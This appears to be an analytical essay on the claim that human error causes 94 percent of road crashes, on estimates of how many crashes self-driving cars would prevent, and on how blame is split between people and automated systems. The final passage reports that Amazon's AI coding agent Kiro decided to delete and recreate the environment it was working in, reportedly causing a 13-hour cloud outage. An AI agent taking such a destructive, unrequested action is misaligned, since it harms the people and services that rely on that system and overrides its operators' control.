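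The Ohio spokesman's reply to Streetsblog USA is some evidence for her view. He accepted that the figure might not tell the whole story, but added that engineering solutions are "meaningless if drivers don't pay attention". That is wrong about many of them, such as crash barriers, which work whether or not the driver is paying attention.

Roads would still need attention even if self-driving cars eventually prevented every crash. Kilcarr reported that Rosekind himself expected the cars to take 20 to 30 years to spread through the market, and many people would be driving themselves on the existing roads in the meantime.

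### What the defenders get right

Human behaviour does feature in most crashes, so Smith had good reason to call the human-error claim "a fine place to start". According to the department's strategy, 11,288 of the 39,254 US road deaths in 2024 were in crashes involving speeding, and 11,904 were in crashes involving alcohol. The two groups overlap, but each makes up more than a quarter of the deaths. Homendy accepted that individuals are responsible for their decisions, and the Streetsblog USA writer had "no reason to doubt" that human error plays a major role in the last stage of a crash.

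The National Safety Council, an American safety organisation, used the figure with more restraint in its 2016 testimony, *Automated Self Driving Vehicle Revolution*. It made the common mistake of applying the figure to fatal crashes, but wrote only that those crashes "have an element of human error" and concluded that vehicle technology must be "part of the solution". It also warned that fully automated vehicles would probably take decades to become common.

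Fulton, who had worked on federal automated-driving policy under Chao, offered a better defence in his January 2026 testimony. He told the House committee that we should not "turn a blind eye to the final critical factor" or to tools that address it. This is sound, because the last failure in a chain can be an excellent place to intervene, even if it does not deserve all the blame. If a crash needed a wet road, worn tyres and a driver going too fast, correcting any one of the three would have prevented it, and the driver's speed may be the easiest to correct.

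A machine that takes over driving may still introduce failures of its own, as Northam's machines did. Fulton acknowledged that new issues might arise, and trusted legislators, regulators and others to deal with them. He also supported a permanent requirement to report crashes and a federal database of autonomous vehicle data, which would help people measure how often those new failures happen.

### The argument without the number

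The government kept making the argument after it stopped using the figure. The department's first safety strategy, published in January 2022, adopted the Safe System approach. According to an article on the website TechYes, the strategy also said that the "overwhelming majority of serious and fatal crashes" include at least one human behavioural issue as a contributing factor. This claim is vaguer than the 94 percent figure and easier to defend, because it leaves room for other contributing factors.

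On its automated-vehicle page, as of July 2026, NHTSA wrote that the higher levels of automation take the human driver out of "the chain of events that can lead to a crash". The page no longer included the percentage or the phrase "tragic fact", and further down NHTSA now endorsed the Safe System approach. The new sentence is accurate, but a reader could easily draw the old conclusion from it. The automated system takes the driver's place in the chain, because something still has to steer and brake.

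The department was more careful in its August 2026 strategy. It argued that automated vehicles could substantially reduce crash risks because they do not get distracted, tired or impaired, but added that they can reach this potential "only by first prioritizing safety in testing, deployment, and operations". The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*, updated in July 2026, is more cautious still and attributes the claim that these technologies may improve safety to "some stakeholders".

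Industry and its supporters continue to use both forms of the argument. Farrah (2025), in *Looking Under the Hood*, told a House subcommittee on behalf of the industry that autonomous vehicles were "removing opportunities for human error". In 2026, Fulton and Shapiro both put the human share at over 90 percent. Fulton attributed his figure to NHTSA, which had taken the number off its website four years earlier.

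## Does the human share of errors tell us how many accidents automation would prevent?

To get from the human share of crashes to a forecast like Rosekind's 19 in 20, we also need to know how many of those crashes a machine would avoid, and how many new ones it would cause. A simple formula combines these:

new rate = H(1 − s·e − (1 − s)·g) + n

- *H* is the human crash rate, here in crashes per million miles.
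- *s* is the share of human crashes that investigators assigned to a driver.
- *e* is the fraction of those crashes that the machine would avoid.
- *g* is the fraction of all the other crashes, such as those assigned to ice or bad brakes, that it would avoid.
- *n* is the rate of new crashes, which the machine causes and a human driver would not have had.

Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles, close to the 4.06 that Teoh and colleagues calculated for human drivers in four American cities, excluding freeways. If s is 94 percent, investigators assigned 3.76 of the 4 crashes to drivers and 0.24 to something else. A machine that avoids half of the first group (e = 0.5) and a fifth of the second (g = 0.2) prevents 1.88 crashes plus about 0.05, leaving 2.07. If it also causes 0.3 new crashes per million miles, the new rate is 2.37, about 41 percent lower than the human rate.

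The values of g and n are invented, but 0.5 is a reasonable guess for e. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers expected self-driving cars to reduce crashes by closer to 50 percent than 94 percent.

The table keeps H at 4 and s at 94 percent and changes only the machine.

| Machine | e | g | n | New rate | Change in crashes |
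|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.37 | −41% |
| Avoids every driver-coded crash, changes nothing else | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | −94% |
| Also avoids half of the other crashes | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 | −97% |
| Avoids more driver-coded crashes than in the example | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.24 | −69% |
| As in the example, but causes many new crashes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.57 | +14% |

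Only the machine in the second row reduces crashes by 94 percent, the full share attributed to human error. It never repeats a human error, makes no new errors, and handles ice no better than a person does. The machines in Northam, the invented town, also had e = 1 and g = 0, but their n was 14.4 per million miles, and crashes there rose by half.

The human share matters less than the long argument about it suggests. If the machine avoids the same fraction of each kind of crash (e = g), s drops out of the formula, so it makes no difference how investigators sorted the crashes. In the worked example, cutting s from 94 to 50 percent lowers the reduction in crashes from 41 to 27.5 percent. Keeping s at 94 percent and raising e from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the reduction to 69 percent.

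Even simple driver-assistance systems differ widely in how many crashes they prevent. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of such systems on 3.7 million General Motors vehicles, in which the reduction in crashes ranged from 3 to 81 percent depending on the system.

The new crashes that automation might cause are harder to predict. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, wrote that an automated car might collide with something because of hardware failures, software bugs, perception errors or reasoning errors. He also gave an example of how preventing old crashes can cause new ones. A driver speeds towards a stopped queue, then swerves into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the car looks exactly like one about to hit the queue. An automated car that took evasive action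 every time would avoid a few real crashes, but it would also swerve or brake needlessly many times a day, which Goodall called impractical and dangerous.

### Why 94 percent is not a ceiling

A machine could also prevent more than 94 percent of crashes, because it can avoid some that investigators attributed to the vehicle or the road. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, Mueller's 2022 presentation for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes one such crash from the 2005–2007 survey. A woman was driving a 1993 Toyota Camry down a curving rural road in the rain, at close to the 40 mph limit. The car, whose rear tyres had no tread, hit a quarter of an inch of standing water, spun across the opposite lane and struck a utility pole.

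The researcher gave the tyres as the critical reason, so this crash is among the 2 percent assigned to vehicles. But the researcher also listed "traveling too fast for conditions" as an associated factor. A machine that slowed down for standing water might well have stayed on the road, and a company that checked its cars' tyres every week would have replaced these long before the crash. In the similar crash described earlier, a pickup with worn rear tyres spun on a wet highway, and the researcher gave the driver's speed as the critical reason. Slower driving could have prevented either crash, though only the pickup's counts towards the 94 percent.

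Other crashes outside the 94 percent also look avoidable. NHTSA estimated that slick roads were the critical reason for 26,000 of the 52,000 crashes assigned to the environment, and glare for another 9,000. An automated car programmed to drive cautiously could slow down on ice, and one with radar would not depend entirely on its cameras in glare. These gains would be small, because only 6 percent of crashes are outside the driver's share.

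### 94 percent of crashes, 52 percent of drivers

The same survey also yields a much lower figure. NHTSA estimated that 3,945,000 drivers were in the crashes it studied, and its researchers assigned the critical reason to 2,046,000 of them, or about 52 percent. In the crashes involving the other 1.9 million drivers, the researchers assigned the critical reason to another driver, a vehicle or the environment, or could not identify one.

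The percentages differ because the average crash involved 1.8 vehicles, while researchers normally chose one critical reason per crash. Even if they had assigned every crash to a driver, at most about 55 percent of drivers would have been assigned one. Some of the drivers outside the 52 percent were probably speeding or distracted too.

The lower figure is more relevant to a company putting its first few hundred driverless cars on the road. Suppose Anna turns left across Ben's path, Ben hits her, and the researcher assigns the critical reason to Anna. Replacing Anna with a machine that never makes such a mistake prevents the crash, but replacing Ben with the same machine prevents it only if the machine reacts better than he did.

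So if a small fleet replaced typical drivers, made none of their critical errors and otherwise drove as they did, it would have only about 52 percent fewer crashes, because other people would still run into it. The 94 percent figure applies only if machines replace all drivers. If they replaced a randomly chosen tenth of drivers, total crashes would fall by about 9 percent.

A machine in Ben's position may react better, however, and Waymo tested this in simulation. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran its taxis (*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes within an autonomous vehicle operating domain*). They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software replaced the *initiator*, the road user whose unexpected move led to the collision, in 52 simulations, and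 the *responder*, who had to react, in 39.

The software avoided every crash as the initiator. As the responder, it avoided 82 percent and made another 10 percent less severe. The remaining 8 percent turned out much as they had in real life, and in all of those another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the simulated responder avoided the vast majority of crashes without braking hard or swerving. In one example, it detected a speeding car that was about to run a red light and slowed down to let it pass.

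These results are better evidence about e than any share of human errors, because the researchers tested the machine. But they come from Waymo's own simulations, based on police records, and Scanlon and colleagues warned that real performance could vary. The method also cannot detect new crashes, because every simulation began with a crash that people had already had. A car that often stopped suddenly for plastic bags could still have passed them all.

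Waymo nevertheless presented the study as support for the old argument. The company said in its announcement that 94 percent of crashes involve human error, that replacing the human driver was therefore an opportunity to improve safety, and that the study "helps validate that belief".

### The Insurance Institute's estimate of one third

The Insurance Institute, which car insurers fund, had published a much lower estimate the year before, using the same government survey. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) sorted the driver-related factors that contributed to each crash into five categories, rather than considering only the single critical reason. They then assumed that self-driving cars would perceive hazards better than people and would never be drunk, ill or asleep, and counted the crashes that those two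 advantages would prevent.

| Driver-related factor | Examples | Share of crashes | With self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving only | distraction, poor visibility, noticing a hazard too late | 23% | avoided |
| Incapacitation | alcohol, drugs, medical problems, sleep | 10% | avoided |
| Planning and deciding | speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% | could remain |
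| Execution and performance | overcorrecting, choosing the wrong evasive manoeuvre | 23% | could remain |
| Predicting | misjudging a gap or another driver's intentions | 17% | could remain |

The two advantages would prevent 33 percent of crashes, leaving 67 percent. The last three rows add up to more than 67 percent because one crash could involve several kinds of error. IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) gives a breakdown without overlap, in which 61 percent of all crashes involved those other driver errors, 4 percent had unknown factors and 2 percent were due to vehicle failure.

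The estimate that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of crashes applies "if automated systems drive too much like people", according to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020). A car with perfect eyesight can still crash if it drives too fast. Mueller and colleagues were mainly warning designers. A passenger who is late for a flight may want the car to speed, and a company may want to please its passengers.

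As with the 94 percent figure, the condition was easy to leave out. Land Line's headline, *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent*, turned a warning about how designers might program the cars into a flat prediction.

The researchers' estimate is probably too low, even for automated cars that speed as people do, because they counted a perception crash as avoided only if the driver had made no other kind of error. If a driver was reading a text message while going slightly too fast, the researchers counted the crash among those that could remain, although an automated car monitoring the road might have stopped in time.

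Other assumptions made the estimate too high. Mueller and colleagues assumed that every vehicle was self-driving, which removes the problem of Anna and Ben. They also assumed that sensors worked perfectly and systems never malfunctioned, which rules out new crashes from those failures. The Uber test car in the fatal 2018 crash did not meet that standard, since it struggled at first to identify the pedestrian and later failed to make the right evasive manoeuvre.

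### The industry's reply

The industry replied on the day the study came out, through Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies, nonprofits and universities. PAVE (2020) objected that a self-driving car has advantages beyond perception and sobriety, because its makers can also program it never to speed or break traffic laws. According to PAVE, the study attributed 38 percent of crashes to those behaviours. PAVE added this to the 34 percent that it took as the study's estimate and arrived at 72 percent.

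The 38 percent is the sum of 23 percent for speeding and 15 percent for illegal manoeuvres, so any crash that involved both is counted twice. This double counting can add at most about three points, because the shares of the four planning and deciding factors in Mueller's slides add up to 44 percent, while crashes with at least one of them make up 41 percent.

The larger problem is that PAVE assumes obeying the law would have prevented all of these crashes. The Camry driver was near the speed limit when she lost control, and a machine doing the same speed on the same tyres would probably have spun too. In the slides, Mueller calls obeying traffic laws only "a starting point", because a car must also drive defensively and adapt to the conditions. Some of the drivers who sped also made errors of prediction or control, which a law-abiding machine might still make.

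PAVE also described the study's estimate as a share of "road deaths" rather than crashes, the same mistake officials had made with the 94 percent figure.

PAVE had a stronger argument about how companies design their cars. In a longer blog post, which Land Line quotes, it compared the study's condition to saying that "a marble won't roll very far if it's not round". PAVE saw only two pieces of evidence that designers would let cars drive like people. One was the Uber crash, which it considered an outlier. The other was the idea that riders might choose speed over safety, but PAVE said no developer had even hinted at offering that choice. The post was less absolute about obeying the law than the statement was. According to Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), PAVE accepted that cars might sometimes break traffic rules,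 but said they would do so to be safer.

PAVE's case seems strong for robotaxis, since the company sets the speed and is responsible for the crashes. It is weaker for cars that people might one day buy, because a manufacturer could lose customers if its cars drove much more slowly in the rain than a competitor's.

Neither side had measured a self-driving car's crash rate. The Insurance Institute in effect assumed that self-driving cars would make bad decisions as often as people do, and PAVE assumed that they would never make the illegal ones. Bellon (2020) reports in *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* that PAVE itself called working out crash avoidance rates "fundamentally speculative", and that a separate car industry group said even a one-third cut in deaths would be something to be proud of.

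### What driverless cars have done since

Researchers can now compare those estimates with one company's real driving. Teoh and colleagues, also at the Insurance Institute, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. That is twice the reduction in the 2020 estimate, so Waymo's cars evidently do not "drive too much like people". The 68 percent figure is close to PAVE's 72 percent but doesn't confirm PAVE's reasoning, because PAVE was adjusting an estimate for a country in which every car drives itself, whereas Waymo's cars shared city streets with human drivers and stayed off freeways.

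The kinds of crash that Waymo avoided fit the story of Anna and Ben, because a machine has much more control over the crashes it would start than over those that other people start. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40 percent less often, and the confidence interval for that figure includes no difference.

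The data also allow a rough estimate of how many crashes the machines cause. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo cars were, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of their 64 crashes, or about 0.2 per million miles. This only approximates the formula's n, because a person might also have had some of those 10 crashes. The count could also miss crashes in which a robotaxi brakes for no good reason and the driver behind hits it, because a researcher reading the company's account might not see the robotaxi as the main contributor.

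Some predictions about difficult manoeuvres now look too pessimistic. In 2020, Shetty and colleagues calculated that when a queue of vehicles blocks a car's view, a left turn across oncoming traffic is certain to be safe only if the oncoming cars are doing no more than 17 mph. In a later article, they estimated that an automated car might have to wait more than three minutes to be as safe as a person making the same turn. But Waymo reports 10 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 262 expected from its human benchmark. A driverless car can also avoid a bad left turn by taking another route, as UPS does with its delivery vans. Nobody would find that solution in a list of drivers' errors, because choosing a route with a difficult turn is not normally considered an error.

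A measured crash rate does not determine the other numbers in the formula. Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people, could mean that its cars avoid 68 percent of human crashes and cause no new ones, or that they avoid 81 percent and cause 0.5 new crashes per million miles.

### The crashes that people prevent

Crash records also leave out nearly everything people do well. When a driver sees a ball roll into the road, guesses that a child will follow and stops in time, no researcher investigates, but the same driver's one crash in ten years might go into a national database as a human error.

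Traffic engineers can estimate how much the crash survey misses by counting *traffic conflicts*, events that would end in a crash unless somebody braked, swerved or took other evasive action. For left turns across oncoming traffic, Shetty and colleagues used an earlier estimate of 1,490 conflicts for every collision. If that is right, people avoid a crash in 1,489 of every 1,490 conflicts, and the survey can include only the remaining one.

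Suppose a machine meets the same 1,490 conflicts and fails to resolve three. It succeeds 99.8 percent of the time but has three times as many crashes as people. Someone who read only the crash file would know only about the one human failure, and might conclude that almost any attentive machine would do better.

The estimate of 1,490 is for a single manoeuvre, and the ratio would be different for others. People also don't deserve full credit for all those escapes, because they create many of the conflicts. A machine that gets into half as many conflicts can be twice as likely to fail in each and have the same crash rate as people. Scanlon and colleagues emphasised the importance of avoiding conflicts by leaving enough space and not surprising other road users. Some of a robotaxi's escapes are also due to people, such as a driver who brakes when the robotaxi pulls out too early.

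Office records have the same gap. Suppose a clerk notices a new bank account number on a familiar supplier's invoice, phones the supplier and discovers a fraud. The discovery will not appear in the firm's log of payment errors, because no wrong payment went out, but an amount the clerk mistypes the next day will. A manager who uses the log to choose an AI agent might pick one that never mistypes an amount, without checking whether it would have flagged the new account number.

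## Who is blamed when a person and a machine share a task?

After an accident, investigators usually have to say who or what was responsible. This is harder when a person and a machine shared the job, especially if one was supposed to catch the other's mistakes. The person often gets the blame, though people sometimes judge the machine more harshly.

### Why investigators often settle on a person

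One common rule is to blame whoever had the last chance to prevent the accident. Green thinks NHTSA's crash survey roughly followed this rule, and he points out that "chance" can mean either that a person could possibly have reacted in time or that a driver in that position probably would have. He suspects the survey used the first, looser meaning, which greatly increases the number of crashes counted as driver error.

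The rule tends to blame people who supervise automation, because their job is to step in when the machine fails, which nearly always gives them the last chance to act. Suppose a machine makes one serious mistake in 500 hours, and its supervisor has two seconds to catch it. A person can react in two seconds, so under the looser meaning the failure is the supervisor's, even if most people would have missed the mistake after 499 hours without one.

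Hindsight also makes an accident look easier to foresee than it was, as the Indiana researchers acknowledged. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023) write in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* that investigators working backwards tend to stop when they reach somebody's action. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, they are more likely to notice the nurse's inattention than the similar packaging of the two drugs, because the packaging causes trouble only when someone is rushed or under stress. People also expect a terrible outcome to have a terrible cause, so a routine slip looks reckless if it kills someone.

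The same decision can look like a violation or like skill, depending on the outcome. When birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after take-off, controllers suggested returning to LaGuardia. The crew landed on the Hudson River instead, and everyone survived. If people had died, investigators might have spent a long time asking why the crew ignored the suggestion.

The psychologist James Reason called the habit of blaming individuals the *person approach*. He contrasted it with the *system approach*, which looks at the conditions in which people work. In his *Swiss cheese model*, each slice is a defence against accidents, each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are *active failures*, such as an operator's mistake, and others are *latent failures*, such as a flawed design or a bad management decision made long before the accident.

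Dekker, another safety researcher, describes an "old view" in which systems are basically safe and human error causes accidents. In the new view, as Green explains it, human error results from circumstances and design. Homendy took the new view too. NASA's flyer for a lecture she gave there, *True or False? 94% of Traffic Crashes Are Due to Human Error* (2023), quotes the engineer Nancy Leveson's statement that human error is "a symptom of a system that needs to be redesigned". The NTSB endorses that statement.

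Taken literally, Leveson's statement goes too far. Some people drive drunk on well-designed roads, and Green himself thinks the old view probably suits some road accidents better. The statement is more useful as advice to keep asking questions after finding somebody's mistake. But investigators can trace causes so far back that the answers stop being useful. Bracco and Ivaldi warn that a careless reading of Reason's model just moves the blame from operators to managers, or to something vague like organisational culture. Hindsight also affects how people judge latent failures, since a weakness that nobody noticed for years can seem obvious after an accident.

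### Did the NTSB blame people in 26 of 27 accidents?

Green supports his criticism of accident investigators with a 2009 study by Holden, who reviewed 27 NTSB investigations and found that the board had attributed 26 of the accidents to a human. Bracco and Ivaldi give the same count, but say that all 27 were major aviation accidents and that investigators considered pilots or flight crew the main cause in 26. The two descriptions differ because "a human" could also be a mechanic or a manager. Neither description includes any other causes the NTSB may have cited for the same accidents.

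Holloway and Johnson's *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents* also counted the other causes. The two researchers each separately sorted every cause and contributing factor in 114 major NTSB reports from 1996 to 2004. In the table, "individuals" means operators and maintenance workers, and "organisations" means companies and regulators. Where they got different results, the table gives both.

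| Type of accident | Reports | Cited individuals | Cited organisations | Cited individuals but no organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 30 | 70% / 73% | 63% | 9 reports |
| Rail | 28 | 61% / 75% | 82% / 93% | 5 / 3 reports |
| Highway | 21 | 76% | 76% / 81% | none |
| All six types | 114 | 59% / 67% | 77% / 83% | 16 / 15 reports |

Holloway and Johnson concluded that the NTSB does not stop investigating once it has found someone to blame. That seems right for highway accidents, where the NTSB never cited an individual without also citing an organisation. It seems less right for aviation, where nearly a third of the reports cited individuals and no organisation. But only about 70 percent of the aviation reports cited individuals at all, well below Holden's 96 percent. Holden presumably studied different accidents or counted differently. His figure is weak evidence that the NTSB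 ignores everything except human error.

The NTSB separates the *probable cause* of an accident from *contributing factors*. In the 21 highway reports, human error appeared more often as a probable cause, and design more often as a contributing factor. Human error was a probable cause in 13 or 14 reports, depending on the researcher, and a contributing factor in five or six. Design was a probable cause in only one or three and a contributing factor in nine or 13. Someone who reads only the probable causes will therefore read mostly about human error. The difference may be partly because bad design often makes injuries worse without causing the crash, as when a coach has no seat belts.

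Holloway and Johnson sometimes disagreed about whether a sentence blamed a person. The NTSB had attributed one crash to a "truckdriver's inability to stop" at a stop sign because the truck's brakes were badly maintained and inadequately inspected. Only one of them counted that as human error by the driver.

Individuals also feature heavily in medical investigations. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* covers 300 investigations of incidents that affected patients. Its researchers labeled the contributing factors by level of the system, and 47 percent of the labels concerned individual people. They found no contributing factors in 70 of the investigations.

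### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped sounding the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid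 and the warning started again.

French investigators blamed a combination of the frozen sensors, the system's feedback, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish also shows how certification rules can leave the pilot as the only candidate for blame. Under those rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it gives that much notice but hands over a confusing emergency, and the plane then crashes, officially only the pilot has failed.

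At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it was actually losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the auxiliary tank the operators relied on stayed full, which misled them. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

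People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because they had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned, and partly because the problem came to light so slowly that investigators had already identified the manufacturer's fault when the public heard about it.

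Elish's idea is hard to apply because we have to decide how much control the person really had. If we call every blamed operator a moral crumple zone, we can't use the term to distinguish fair blame from unfair blame. The Air France pilots are a hard case. Elish accepts that they should have had the time and knowledge to recover from the stall, but thinks years of monitoring automated aircraft had left the two junior pilots badly prepared for it. Both can be true, in which case the pilots deserve some of the blame, but less than they got.

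### The Uber test car in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, which Homendy used as an example, is a good test of Elish's idea because the NTSB published what both the operator and the machine did. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 45 miles per hour and was about 370 feet away. The system kept tracking her but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what its braking was designed to handle. Uber had also designed it not to brake in an emergency to soften a collision, because the operator was supposed to step in.

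The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on the company's safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian, who crossed outside a crosswalk and had drugs in her blood that can impair judgement.

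The NTSB described the system's failure to recognise a pedestrian and its lack of emergency braking, but left both out of its statement of causes, except perhaps as results of Uber's poor risk assessment. This omission and the early reaction to the crash are both close to what Elish describes. She quotes the Tempe police chief, who told a reporter soon after the crash that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the operator.

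Yet the operator had much more control than Elish's definition suggests. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and her job was to watch the road. Uber may have given her a task that people are known to do badly, but many people would have done it without looking at a phone throughout the trip.

The NTSB's six recommendations all concerned how companies and governments manage testing. Two were addressed to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state vehicle agencies and one to Uber. Green regards the case as a perfect example of the old view of human error, but that description fits the probable cause better than it fits the recommendations.

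The NTSB was also inconsistent about human error in general. It told the Senate, in testimony about the Tempe investigation, that most of the 36,560 American road deaths in 2018 "can be directly linked to human error" and that automated vehicles could reduce the number significantly. A few years later, Homendy began campaigning against similar claims as the agency's chair.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

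In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, a hands-free driver-assistance system, hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio and killed the driver. Eight days later, another hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing two people. According to the NTSB (2026), neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered in the moments before impact.

The NTSB concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. It also found problems with Ford's design and with federal oversight. The table compares these findings with those from Tempe.

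| | Tempe, 2018 | San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or operator | Did not watch the road because of her phone | Relied too much on the automation |
| Design | System did not recognise the pedestrian and left emergency braking to the operator | Driver monitoring missed glances away from the road; drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit |
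| Company management | Poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, too little done about complacency | |
| Government oversight | Arizona did too little to oversee testing | No federal performance standards or requirement to record crash data |

The monitoring failure makes it hard to separate the driver's part from that of the design. Ford's cars were supposed to check that the driver was paying attention, but the system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. A driver who gets no warning when looking away may reasonably conclude that it is safe. "Overreliance" describes the driver's mistake, but better monitoring could have made it less likely.

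In its recommendations, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford for better driver monitoring, federal standards, and requirements to record crash data and report crashes automatically. Without such data, manufacturers often do not know enough about a crash to report it to NHTSA as they should.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to expect drivers to stay vigilant in partially automated cars and take over immediately when the automation fails. Yet people seem to hold drivers primarily responsible, even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided.

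### Experiments on who gets the blame

Real accidents cannot easily show whether people treat humans and machines differently, because the person and the machine rarely make the same mistake. Researchers can solve this by writing two versions of a story that differ only in whether the person or the machine was driving.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied blame using stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each shared car had a main driver and a backup who could override the main driver, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories only the backup made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the main driver would have missed. In others both made a mistake, because the main driver failed to swerve away from a pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene.

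When only the backup made a mistake, participants blamed humans and machines about equally. When both drivers made mistakes, they blamed the human more. In the first study, which had 786 participants, human drivers scored about 17 points higher than machines. The results below come from the 382 people in the second study who read about cars shared by a human and a machine, and they cover stories in which nobody swerved. Scores combine ratings of blame and causal responsibility, and higher scores mean more blame. The machine's score also combines ratings of the car and the company that made it. The human scores are sums of coefficients from the researchers' regression.

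| Who was driving | As main driver | As backup |
|---|---|---|
| Human, sharing with a machine | 73 | 70 |
| Machine, sharing with a human | 60 | 49 |
| Machine, driving alone | 76 | |

A machine got considerably less blame when it shared the car with a human than when it drove alone. Having two drivers to blame does not fully explain this, because in the first study a machine that was the main driver scored 68 for blame if its backup was another machine and 57 if its backup was human. That comparison has a weakness, since a company that supplies both machines might seem responsible for both mistakes. But that would not explain why participants blamed the human more than the machine when each had made one mistake.

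Perceived ability does not explain it either, because participants rated humans and machines equally competent. Participants also did not follow the last-chance rule. Having the last chance to act made little difference to a human's score in the second study, and a machine scored lower as the backup than as the main driver.

The result may not apply to every kind of crash, because in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, participants did not blame humans significantly more than machines. Awad and colleagues see a parallel in the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, when neither the car nor its driver braked for a truck. A rumour spread in the press that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it. The researchers worry that juries will also put too much blame on drivers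 and too little on manufacturers, so they suggest that federal rules may work better than lawsuits.

Other experiments have found the opposite bias. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) ran two experiments, with 198 and 317 participants, using stories about a crash caused by either a human driver or an automated car. The human and the car never shared the driving. In both experiments, participants blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistakes.

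The difference was small, and the complexity of the situation mattered much more. In the second experiment, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations and 47 in complex ones. For simple situations alone, that experiment did not clearly show that people blamed machines more. The participants came from an online work platform and were not fully representative of the public.

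Franklin and colleagues expected people to be more forgiving when a machine faced something novel, such as having to cross a centre line illegally to get round a stopped vehicle. Participants still blamed the machine more than a person in these cases. They also thought machines were more likely than humans to make a mistake, so they were not blaming the machines for falling short of high expectations. The researchers think people may hold machines to a higher standard, but they did not test this.

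Awad and colleagues cite two studies from 2015. In one, by Malle and colleagues, people sometimes blamed a robot more than a human for the same decision. In the other, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same error.

These results are only partly consistent. A machine seems to get less blame when a human nearby has also made a mistake, and somewhat more when it acts alone. But when only one driver was at fault, Awad and colleagues found equal blame, while Franklin and colleagues found that the machine got more. Either way, always moving some of the blame from the person to the machine would not correct the bias, because in some cases people already blame the machine too much.

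### "User error" at Amazon

Companies now face the same question with AI agents. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service failed after engineers used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to change it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. They said the resulting outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China.

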